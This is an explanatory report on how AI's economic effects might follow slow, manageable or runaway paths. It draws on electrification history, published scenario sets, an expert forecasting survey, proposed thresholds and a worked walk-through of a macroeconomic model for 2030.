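# Slow, manageable or runaway: three paths for AI as a general-purpose technology, and how to tell them apart

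## General-purpose technologies and the three paths

A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Economists credit such technologies with much of long-run growth, and many expect artificial intelligence (AI) to join the list. But published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude, as Korinek, Jones and colleagues note in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic. In their own scenarios for the United States, output in 2030 is 1.6 to 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Anyone who has to plan around AI therefore needs a way to judge whether its effects will be slow, powerful but manageable, or so fast that the rest of society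 cannot keep up.

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined general-purpose technologies by three traits. Such technologies are pervasive, they improve over time and so become cheaper to use, and they make research and development more productive in the industries that use them. Electric motors have the third trait because, besides cutting energy costs, they let engineers design better factories.

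The case that AI is pervasive is good for office work but weak so far for physical work, because language models can draft, translate and review text in almost any business but cannot wire a house. The case for improvement is the clearest, because each generation of models has done things the previous one could not. AI can also support further inventions. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 cut the time needed to predict a protein's structure from months to minutes, and drug researchers now build on its predictions.

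Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, concludes that AI may well be the quintessential general-purpose technology. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, an essay from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, is more guarded and leaves open the possibility that AI is only a very effective narrow technology. Even if AI is a general-purpose technology, the term describes how broadly a technology spreads, not how quickly. Electricity, an undisputed example, took about forty years to show up in factory productivity.

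### Electricity and the computer

Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and within about two years electric motors were driving factory machines. Yet in 1900 motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* The share passed 50 percent only around 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929, as David and Wright report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). Productivity growth also picked up late. For about three decades, American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

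The delay had a lot to do with factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the plant, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. A column on History News Network describes how builders stacked these factories on many floors around the engine. The machines stood where the belts could reach them. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved some fuel but left the rest of the factory unchanged. Many owners also gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, often by adding motors to the equipment they already had.

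The large gains came when every machine got its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts, so buildings could be lighter and have a single floor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, judges the resulting increase in output from the same labour and capital more important than the energy saved. But these gains required a new factory, and scrapping a steam-era plant that still worked was seldom profitable. Electricity was also expensive at first, and the real price that regional utilities charged fell substantially only after about 1914 to 1917.

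When applying this history to AI, it matters that electricity did not produce the 1920s surge alone. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to hire and organise more carefully. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electricity and these changes in the labour market.

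The other qualification is that slow learning may explain less of the delay than the familiar story suggests. *Powering Up productivity*, a study of American manufacturing from 1890 to 1940, compares industries that needed much energy with those that needed little, in places nearer to and farther from early hydroelectric plants. It finds that gains in labour productivity came quickly and lasted, and that reorganisation followed soon after the power arrived. Perhaps factories with cheap power and large energy bills gained at once, but most factories in 1900 had neither. If so, much of the forty years was the time electricity took to become worth buying for an ordinary plant. AI reaches new users over computers and networks they already own, so on this reading its lag could be a good deal shorter.

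In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David used the history of electrification to explain a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow had described three years earlier: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The statistics got worse at first, with American output per hour rising by only 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, according to David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). A surge followed, which economists usually date from about 1995 to 2004. Some economists call this pattern, in which productivity growth sags while firms reorganise and rises later, the productivity J-curve. The surge did not last, and since 2007 output per hour has grown by an average of 1.6 percent a year, against 2.3 percent from 1947 to 2007, according to ITIF.

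### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and GDP growth is the yearly rise in that value after inflation. Korinek and colleagues assume that without AI the American economy would grow by 2 percent a year. About 0.3 percentage points of that would come from more workers and the rest from higher output per worker.

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. A law office whose staff review 2,000 contracts in 1,000 hours has a labour productivity of two contracts an hour. If they review 2,200 contracts in the same hours, labour productivity rises by 10 percent.

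Total factor productivity (TFP), economists' usual measure of technical progress, is the part of output that more labour and capital do not account for. Suppose the law office also bought 10 percent more equipment. Economists weight each input by its share of income, which in the United States is roughly 60 percent for labour and 40 percent for capital. The equipment then accounts for 4 of the 10 points of extra output, and the other 6 are TFP growth.

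The labour share, here 60 percent, is the part of national income that goes to workers. It can matter as much as growth does. If output rises by a third while the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, workers as a group earn the same as before, because 45 percent of the larger output equals 60 percent of the original. The most extreme Anthropic scenario comes close to this.

A task is one type of work within a job. A lawyer reviews contracts, negotiates and calms clients, and AI may be able to do only one of these. Automation means AI does the task in place of the worker, as when software reviews the contract and no person reads it. Augmentation means AI makes the worker more productive, as when the lawyer still reads the contract but finishes in half the time.

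In the model of Korinek and colleagues, an equal fall in the cost of a task such as a contract review raises TFP by about the same amount whether AI automates the task or augments the worker doing it. But automation moves the whole wage for that task to the owners of the capital, even if the cost saving is small. ITIF still prefers automation on economic grounds, because it frees the worker entirely to produce something else. That argument is sound as long as there is something else for the worker to do, and much of the disagreement about AI is over whether there will be.

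### Capability, use and effect

People who argue about AI and the economy are often answering different questions: what AI can do, how much firms and households use it, and how that use affects output, wages and jobs. Capability, use and economic effects can arrive decades apart, as they did with electricity. A motor could run a factory machine in the early 1880s, but motors did not supply half of factory power until around 1919, and productivity surged in the decade after that.

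In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek says that even AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it. His model separates what AI can do from how much people use it. In its middle scenario, AI in 2030 can do or help with 30 percent of the economy's tasks (the affected share), and people use it for 40 percent of that work (its diffusion), so AI has a part in 12 percent of all work. Wider use of existing AI systems would raise that figure without any technical progress, while a much better system that nobody adopts would leave it unchanged.

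Even where AI is in use, other obstacles can delay its effects. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise work by the economist Benjamin Jones on research and development. Even with unlimited machine intelligence, he argues, innovators would still have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and people willing to adopt the result. A drug that AI designs in an afternoon still needs clinical trials. Some effects will also be missing from GDP, which does not count household chores. For example, an AI agent that pays someone's bills saves time without adding to measured output.

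*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) broke down the variation in experts' economic forecasts by source. Most of it came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. Two economists can therefore agree on a model's test results and still expect very different economic outcomes over the next decade.

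### The three paths

On the slow path, AI's effect on growth and jobs stays within the economy's ordinary variation. Firms use AI, some occupations shrink, and a careful researcher with good data can find the effect, but GDP and unemployment look much as they would have without AI. This can happen because AI does few valuable tasks reliably, because firms adopt it slowly, or because it saves them little when they do. Even a general-purpose technology can stay on this path for a long time, as electricity did.

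On the manageable path, AI changes output and work substantially, but displaced workers find other jobs and institutions keep up. In ITIF's example, if AI automates half of legal work, legal services become cheaper, customers spend the savings on restaurant meals and personal trainers, and those businesses hire more workers. This adjustment takes time, and ITIF is confident there will be enough of it, largely because of historical precedents such as electricity. Edison first lit a home with electricity in 1882, but it didn't reach 90 percent of American homes until the late 1940s.

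On the runaway path, growth or displacement goes beyond modern experience and happens too fast for society to adjust. A feedback loop might drive it, with better AI doing the research that produces still better AI. It could also happen without one, possibly even while output was booming, if AI took over so much office work within a few years that people could not change occupations fast enough. According to Dafoe, workers did well out of the last two centuries of technology arguably because the new machines required their labor. AI may not, so past recoveries may be a poor guide.

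Early on, these paths are hard to tell apart. Korinek and colleagues observe that AI has so far had muted effects on the labour market even as its use has grown rapidly. That is equally consistent with effects that stay small and with the opening years of a drastic change. In their scenarios, almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

### What turns on the answer

Governments cannot easily prepare for all three paths at once. Retraining suits the manageable path, where an office worker who loses a job can train for another that employers want to fill. It helps much less if AI takes over the new occupation before the course ends. The experts Karger and colleagues surveyed strongly favour retraining and similar targeted measures. The general public supports those measures as well as a job guarantee and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work.

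The path AI takes affects tax revenue because governments raise so much of it from wages. A falling labour share shrinks that base even while GDP grows, and the problem is near enough that Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner devoted *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) to it. Very fast growth could also bring in a lot of revenue, which is why Anthropic's Jack Clark told NPR that policymakers should get ready to spend. That revenue would depend on how well governments tax capital owners' income.

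Income support is a harder question because the need for it differs so much between the paths. Anthropic argues in a policy document that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, the central challenge will be sharing the gains rather than achieving growth. On the slow path, there would be little need for a large new system of payments. On the runaway path, unemployment insurance designed for short spells between jobs would have to support the nearly one in five cognitive workers who have no job in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

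The pace of AI development is also partly a policy choice. If the economy is on the slow path, holding AI back reduces output and protects few people. A few years' delay could help a great deal if the economy is heading for the runaway path, because it would give workers, schools and legislatures time to adjust. A government that waits for unemployment figures to confirm that path will have lost some of that time.

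## Drawing the lines between the paths

The descriptions of the slow, manageable and runaway paths are still too loose to test. If American GDP grew by 2.7 percent next year and unemployment rose by half a point, a believer in any of the three paths could fit that news to it. A testable description would include an observation that could rule the path out. Writing one requires deciding what to sort futures by, how far ahead to look, and where to put the thresholds.

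### What published scenarios sort by

The most common way to separate the paths is by what AI will be able to do. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four possible states of AI in 2030. If progress stalls, AI still does tasks that take people hours, but it needs detailed prompting and checking. If progress slows, it handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If progress continues, it can do many professional tasks on a computer that take a person a month. If progress accelerates, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities and judge the evidence too thin to discount any of the four.

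An annex to their paper turns these descriptions into rules about the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete in half of its attempts. In software engineering, that length had been doubling about every seven months, and it continues at that pace in the continuing scenario. Each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before in the slowing scenario and 10 percent less time in the accelerating scenario. The stalling scenario allows only one more doubling.

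The stalling rule has already failed. It allows one more doubling after GPT-5, which could do software tasks of 217 minutes, so its ceiling is about seven hours. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts the leading models at 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Hobbs and colleagues call their projections illustrative, and progress could still stall at a higher level.

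The other three rules take longer to separate. After two years, task length would be about 6 times its starting value in the slowing scenario, 11 times in the continuing one and 16 times in the accelerating one. Measurement error could easily hide differences of that size. After 56 months, roughly mid-2030, task length would be about 25 times its starting value in the slowing scenario and about 250 times in the continuing one. That gap is easier to detect, but by then it would be too late to act on the result.

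Even a perfect measurement of task length would not settle the economic question, because task length doesn't capture how widely people use AI or what effects it has. The modest, substantial and extreme scenarios from Korinek and colleagues vary both what AI can do and how widely people use it.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, adds a political dimension in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. CFG acknowledges that neither dimension is precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate. Some of the stories are easier to check than the dimensions. In Plateau, for example, a shortage of training data limits progress, American investment stalls, and by 2027 smaller and cheaper models are running locally. Concentration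 greatly affects who holds power over AI, but it is a poor guide to whether a displaced office worker finds another job.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes two scenarios by the role AI plays. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, it can replace workers and researchers entirely, and firms can add more AI workers by buying more computing power. Sytsma simulated both economies many times from 2025 to 2045 under different assumptions. Agent World's economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's, and by 2045 it was on average three to four times as large.

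A few extreme simulations pull that average up. The median difference is 2.6 points, and in about 2 percent of simulations Tool World grows faster, because the AI agents are inefficient and short of computing power. Agent World therefore ranges from a modest gain to explosive growth. The model assumes that AI is safe and that the transition is frictionless. It also leaves out job displacement, so it can't show whether workers would fail to find new jobs.

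Ability to adjust is the least common basis for sorting, although it separates the manageable path from the runaway one. *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), a white paper from the World Economic Forum, comes closest, building its scenarios by combining the advance of AI with the development of talent. In its Supercharged Progress scenario, exponential breakthroughs in AI meet a workforce that is widely ready for them, and productivity soars. But readiness is only a forecast of adjustment. People can complete training and still find that nobody is hiring, so the number of displaced workers who end up in new jobs is a safer measure.

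### Similar AI, different economies

The Government Office for Science scores its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six factors: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The previous edition treated labour displacement as part of adoption. The 2026 edition separates the two to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. This separation is most clearly useful in two scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy.

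Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 on capability, which means AI in 2030 matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can automate most of what a remote worker does. Adoption is high in both, at 4 and 5. But displacement is 2 in Augmented Growth and 4 in Transformation Economy.

In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mostly use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff. Unemployment stays stable, growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s, and better-paid workers spend more in restaurants and on building work. In Transformation Economy, an AI replacement costs far less than an employee, and competition pushes firms to accept the legal risks of using one. Most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and unemployment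 reaches recession levels. Lower wages then reduce consumer spending enough to cancel nearly all of the expected growth.

These are stories written to stress-test policy, so they show only that both outcomes are coherent. The weak growth in Transformation Economy is also partly specific to Britain, because much of the profit goes to American AI companies. The United States would keep more of that profit, so the same technology might bring both fast growth and high unemployment there.

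Slower AI progress can still be disruptive. The scenarios called Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 on capability, but displacement is 1 in Slow Burn and 3 in Open Frontier, where cheap, freely available models let firms in exposed industries lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026, whereas the OECD's stalling scenario describes AI much like today's. Two people who expect "slow" AI progress may therefore expect quite different technology.

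Other labels cause similar trouble. Augmented Growth uses "augmented" to describe an economy on the manageable path, where AI makes workers more productive and most of them keep their jobs. Some people use the same word for an economy on the runaway path, where AI adds so much labour and research that change outpaces everyone's ability to adjust.

"Runaway" is ambiguous too. Some people use it only for growth that feeds on itself, but the runaway path here includes any change too fast for society to absorb. In Take-Off, the Government Office for Science's fifth scenario, AI automates AI research and so feeds its own progress, yet economic growth only reaches the rates of the postwar boom. Take-Off belongs on the runaway path because unemployment is above recession levels.

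### What experts expect

Karger and colleagues offer the best evidence on how much experts think AI's economic effects depend on its capabilities. They asked people to forecast the American economy, first without assuming any particular level of AI and then assuming that AI had reached a given level by 2030. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. About 3 percent of the experts they contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this.

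Their three scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people can today, and leave open how many people use it:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and write literature reviews at the level of a good PhD student. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
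- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

Economists on average gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters were slightly more sceptical, giving the slow scenario 45 percent and the rapid one 13 percent. The public gave rapid progress 18 percent. A separate expert panel in February 2026 put higher probabilities on rapid progress, but its economic forecasts were similar.

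The table below shows the economists' median forecasts for 2030. The growth figures are averages for 2025 to 2029, and the first column combines each economist's views on all the possibilities.

| | Overall | Slow AI | Moderate AI | Rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Unemployment rate, percent | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Labour share of output, percent | 54.3 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 52.0 |
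| Working hours assisted by generative AI, percent | 10.1 | 8.0 | 12.9 | 24.2 |

The growth forecasts in the rapid column are surprisingly low. AI that outperforms people at most work, including physical work, adds only 1.3 percentage points to annual growth compared with slow AI. After rapid progress, the economists expect growth of 3.5 percent by the late 2040s, superforecasters 4.0 percent, the public 4.5 percent, and the AI company staff and policy researchers together 5.3 percent.

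Economists expect a larger change in work. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. Overall, they forecast a rate of 61 percent in 2030, or about 59 percent if AI progress is rapid. With rapid progress, they forecast 55 percent by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that decline, about 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of wealth by then, up from 71 percent in 2023.

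In their written explanations, economists cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, an ageing population, and limited supplies of energy and chips. These are serious reasons, but the survey also displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues concede that forecasters may have anchored on it. The economists were also more worried than the medians suggest. Their pooled forecasts for 2050 if progress is rapid give about one chance in seven that participation falls below 45 percent, and one in ten that growth exceeds 8 percent.

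Most of the variation in the forecasts came from individual economists' own uncertainty rather than disagreement between them. For GDP growth in 2030, this uncertainty accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation, disagreement about economic effects for 16 percent, and disagreement about the pace of AI for only 0.3 percent. For labour force participation in 2050, the two kinds of disagreement accounted for about 40 percent and 0.2 percent. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people instead disagree mainly about AI and largely agree on the economics.

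A rough calculation shows why disagreement about the pace of AI has so little effect on these growth forecasts. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability below 7 percent, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If two economists at those values both thought rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts would differ by only 0.13 points. If they both thought it would add ten points, their forecasts would differ by 1.3 points. The finding therefore depends on how little growth these economists expect even from very capable AI. The pace of AI would matter much more among people who expect explosive growth.

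The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts a dispute over which of them is likelier as a dispute about economics. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so two people can accept it and still imagine very different machines. Karger and colleagues think such ambiguity had a limited effect, and the gap between 16 and 0.3 percent is wide enough that the ranking probably holds despite these problems.

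Although 72 percent of the economists supported retraining, they expected it to raise participation by just half a percentage point by 2030, and several doubted that labour market policies could keep up with rapid automation. Only 14 percent supported a job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public.

### Working lines

Since similar AI can lead to such different economies, it makes sense to sort the paths by economic outcome and by whether workers adjust, and to treat capability and use as evidence of where the outcome is heading. The horizon is 2030, as in most of the published sets. The thresholds below are this reference's own, and all of them measure AI's effect against the no-AI path, the course the economy would have followed without AI.

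| Path | Effect on annual GDP growth, averaged over two years | Effect on the share of adults with a job |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI adds less than 0.5 points | AI lowers it by less than 0.5 points |
| Manageable | AI adds 0.5 to 4 points | AI lowers it by 0.5 points or more, but the gap stays under 3 points or stops widening within two years |
| Runaway | AI adds more than 4 points | AI lowers it by 3 points or more, and the gap has widened for two years running |

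An economy is on the slow path only if both effects are in the top row. If either effect is in the bottom row, it is on the runaway path. Every other combination puts it on the manageable path.

The lower growth line sits just below the effect of the late-1990s computer boom, which added about 0.65 points a year to TFP growth by one estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. If AI adds less than that, its effect is hard to call substantial. The upper line corresponds to total growth of about 6 percent, assuming 2 percent without AI. American growth averaged 4.1 percent from 1951 to 1973, so 6 percent would be about one and a half times the rate of the postwar boom, even though the population is growing more slowly.

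For jobs, half a point is about 1.4 million Americans and 3 points about 8 million. A deep recession can eliminate more jobs than that, so the test also depends on whether the gap keeps widening. Suppose AI displaces 1 percent of workers every year, and each year half of the displaced workers still without a job find one. The number without work rises at first but levels off at 2 percent of the workforce, even though displacement continues. If displacement speeds up every year, or the share who find jobs keeps falling, the number keeps climbing because AI is displacing workers faster than they can find new jobs.

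By these lines, economists' forecasts for rapid AI still fall on the manageable path. They expect growth to be 1.3 points higher than with slow AI. Their participation and unemployment forecasts together imply that the share of adults with a job in 2030 will be a little under 3 points lower, which is close to the line. The gap reaches about 4.5 points by 2050, but thresholds meant for 2030 are too strict for a change spread over a quarter of a century. Sytsma's Agent World is harder to place because it adds about 4 points to growth on average, right at the upper line, but the typical simulation falls below that line.

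The obvious weakness of these tests is that nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. Economists' overall forecasts for growth to 2030 range from about 1 percent to 4 percent, so an AI effect of half a percentage point could easily be hidden by other causes. We will therefore often have to estimate whether AI is on the slow path or the manageable one. An effect of 4 percentage points would be much easier to detect.

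### Hard cases

AI capability could advance quickly while its use spreads slowly. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that better AI will bring wider adoption, but accepts that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could prevent it. Economists in the Karger survey expect AI to assist with only about a quarter of working hours in 2030, even after rapid progress. If the share stayed nearer its 2024 level of about 3 percent, AI would probably add less than half a percentage point to growth, and the economy would be on the slow path however capable the technology was. That classification could soon change, because firms can adopt an existing system much faster than anyone can invent a new one.

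High growth with stable jobs is usually the manageable path. Augmented Growth is an example, and it would stay on that path even if AI added 3 points a year to growth. If AI added 5 points, the economy would be on the runaway path even with everyone still employed. Growth would rise from 2 percent to 7 percent, so the economy would double in about ten years instead of 35, and power grids, courts and regulators would have to keep up. Even in the much milder Augmented Growth, demand for AI exceeds the supply of electricity and data centres. A government facing runaway growth with stable jobs would need power stations more than income support, so it matters which of the two tests put the economy on the runaway path.

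Transformation Economy, the case of low growth with heavy displacement, is on the runaway path. Judged by GDP alone, it would be on the slow path, because the fall in consumer spending hides AI's effects. The Government Office for Science gives no employment figure to compare with the 3-point line, but workers are losing jobs faster than the economy can absorb them. Half of those displaced find no new job, and without intervention unemployment keeps rising after 2030.

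The hardest path to classify is one that looks slow until 2028 and then speeds up. In both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the large, sudden workforce shifts come from 2029 onwards, while in Slow Burn AI progress slows only after 2028. Even with excellent data, an economist at the end of 2028 might see little difference between the three. Averages over long periods make the paths even harder to tell apart. If AI added nothing to growth for three years and then 6 points in each of the next two, the five-year average would be 2.4 points, well within the manageable range, although the economy was already on the runaway path. The two-year average in the growth test avoids that mistake, but it cannot give advance warning. The accurate verdict in 2028 would be "slow so far", with separate probabilities for 2030 based on what AI can do in 2028 and how quickly firms are adopting it.

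## Working out what each path implies in numbers

To judge in advance which path the economy is on, we have to turn a forecast of AI's abilities and use into a forecast of growth and jobs. Korinek and colleagues built a model that does this for the United States up to 2030. Its central step is one multiplication, and readers can check most of the rest with a calculator.

Anthropic, an AI developer, published the model and gains if investors expect AI to have large effects. According to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, the scenarios appeared two months before Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its filing implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based largely on the earnings of the world's knowledge workers. But Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and publish every equation, so anyone who distrusts the inputs can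 substitute others.

### The inputs

The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks, each of which people perform many times. AI affects only the cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers. Five numbers describe AI in 2030:

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share (m): the part of the economy's tasks, weighted by wages, that AI can do or help with | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
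| Diffusion (d): the part of that work people do with AI | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task (a), as a natural logarithm | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share: the part of AI's work it does in place of a worker | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

Economists measure gains like these in logarithms so that successive gains can be added. A gain of 0.45 means an hour of work produces 1.57 times as much, or the task becomes 36 percent cheaper. A gain of 0.30 makes it 26 percent cheaper, and 0.80 makes it 55 percent cheaper.

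The 2030 values are assumptions, though some are based on data. Field trials and evidence from firms that use AI heavily support a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 today. An earlier estimate, based on conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude, was 1.6, and Korinek and colleagues use a much lower starting value. The automation shares also draw on data about Claude's use. About half of its use in the chat application looks like automation, as does about three quarters of its use through the developer interface.

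American history is the guide for how many new tasks to assume. From 1947 to 1987, the economy created roughly as many tasks for people as it automated. From 1987 to 2017, it created about half as many as it automated. The extreme scenario assumes no new tasks, which is worse for workers than either period.

### From cheaper tasks to higher productivity

The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small cost saving in one activity raises economy-wide total factor productivity (TFP) by the saving times that activity's share of total spending. If bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of spending and becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2 percent.

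To apply this to AI, imagine an economy that spends $100, of which $60 goes to workers. In the substantial scenario, AI can do or help with 30 percent of what those workers do, which is $18 of work. People use it for 40 percent of that, or $7.20. The gain of 0.45 on $7.20 is a saving of about $3.24, so TFP rises by about 3.2 percent. In general:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × m × d × a

The three scenarios for 2030 then work out as follows:

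- Modest: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.0072, or 0.7 percent
- Substantial: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.0324, or 3.2 percent
- Extreme: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.144, or 14.4 percent

The exact results are 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent. The rule is therefore good enough for the modest and substantial scenarios, but it overshoots by about two percentage points in the extreme one. Its result there, 0.144, is a change in logarithms, which equals an ordinary increase of 15.5 percent.

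It overshoots because it holds each task's share of spending fixed. In the model, tasks depend on each other, so when a task becomes 55 percent cheaper, firms buy only about 50 percent more of it. Total spending on the task falls by a third, and further savings on it matter less to the economy. A law firm with nearly free contract reviews still needs people to negotiate the contracts. Negotiation becomes a weak link, a task that AI does not speed up and that limits the output of everything that depends on it.

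### From productivity to GDP

GDP rises by much more than TFP because AI makes equipment more profitable, so investors build more of it. In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8.3 percent and the price of renting capital rises by 4.6 percent. The model assumes the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in that price, so the economy ends up with about 14 percent more capital.

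Capital earns a little over 40 percent of income in this scenario, so the extra capital adds about 5.5 percent to output. TFP adds 3 percent, and higher unemployment subtracts about half a percent. The total is 8 percent, close to the exact figure of 8.3 percent.

Most of the GDP gain therefore depends on a very large investment boom. The model's capital stock is worth about 3.5 times annual output, so 14 percent more capital by 2030 is roughly $16 trillion. The extreme scenario needs about $66 trillion of extra capital and the modest one less than $3 trillion. Truthdig puts this year's capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle at over $800 billion. At that pace, the five companies would spend just under $3 trillion between mid-2026 and the start of 2030.

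Other firms will invest too, and power stations and office equipment also count as capital, but the substantial scenario still requires several times the present building effort. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption implies more investment than historical saving rates would support. They defend it by arguing that investors worldwide finance computing equipment and that firms can build it in a year or two. When they reduce the response of capital from 3 percent to 1 percent, the GDP gain falls from 8.3 to 6.4 percent in the substantial scenario and from 32.4 to 21.3 percent in the extreme one.

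GDP also overstates how much better off people are, because some of the extra output only replaces worn-out equipment. The model assumes that capital wears out at 5 percent a year, so replacing what wears out of $16 trillion in capital costs $0.8 trillion a year, nearly a third of the substantial scenario's GDP gain. The cost could be higher for AI, because computer chips become obsolete faster than the average machine.

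### Who gets the gains

When AI automates a task, the whole wage for that task goes to the owners of capital. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of the economy's work and automates three quarters of that, or 9 percent of all work. New tasks for people offset a quarter of the loss, so workers lose a net 6.75 percent of their tasks. Reducing a labour share of 60 percent by 6.75 percent gives 56 percent, which is almost exactly the model's result.

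Two smaller effects nearly cancel out here. A growing share of spending goes to weak links, which helps workers, but the higher price of capital hurts them. In the extreme scenario, the same shortcut gives a labour share of 44 percent, compared with the exact figure of 45 percent.

Wages can rise even when workers' share of income falls. In the substantial scenario, average wages rise by 2.1 percent under the model's normal assumption about capital, because part of the productivity gain goes to the owners of scarce equipment. If investors could add any amount of capital at an unchanged price, workers would receive the whole gain and wages would rise by 5.6 percent.

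Wages fall when AI replaces a lot of labour but saves little money. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk with software that costs almost as much as the clerk did. The clerk's entire wage goes to capital, but the economy gains hardly anything. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies".

In the substantial scenario, AI makes each task 36 percent cheaper. Solving the model's equations with the scenario's other inputs unchanged shows that average wages would fall below the no-AI path if AI made each task less than about 25 percent cheaper. Wages would also fall below it, by 1.6 percent, if capital responded only a third as strongly as the model assumes.

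In a harsher example, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's technology with weakly responding capital and the extreme scenario's automation, lack of new tasks and slow re-employment. GDP is 7.2 percent higher even though most workers lose income, and total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the economy's gain.

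### The results for 2030

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth over the previous year, percent | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Labour share, percent | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Cognitive wages, percent above or below the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Other wages, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
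| Cognitive employment, percent change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers, percent | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment among all workers, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

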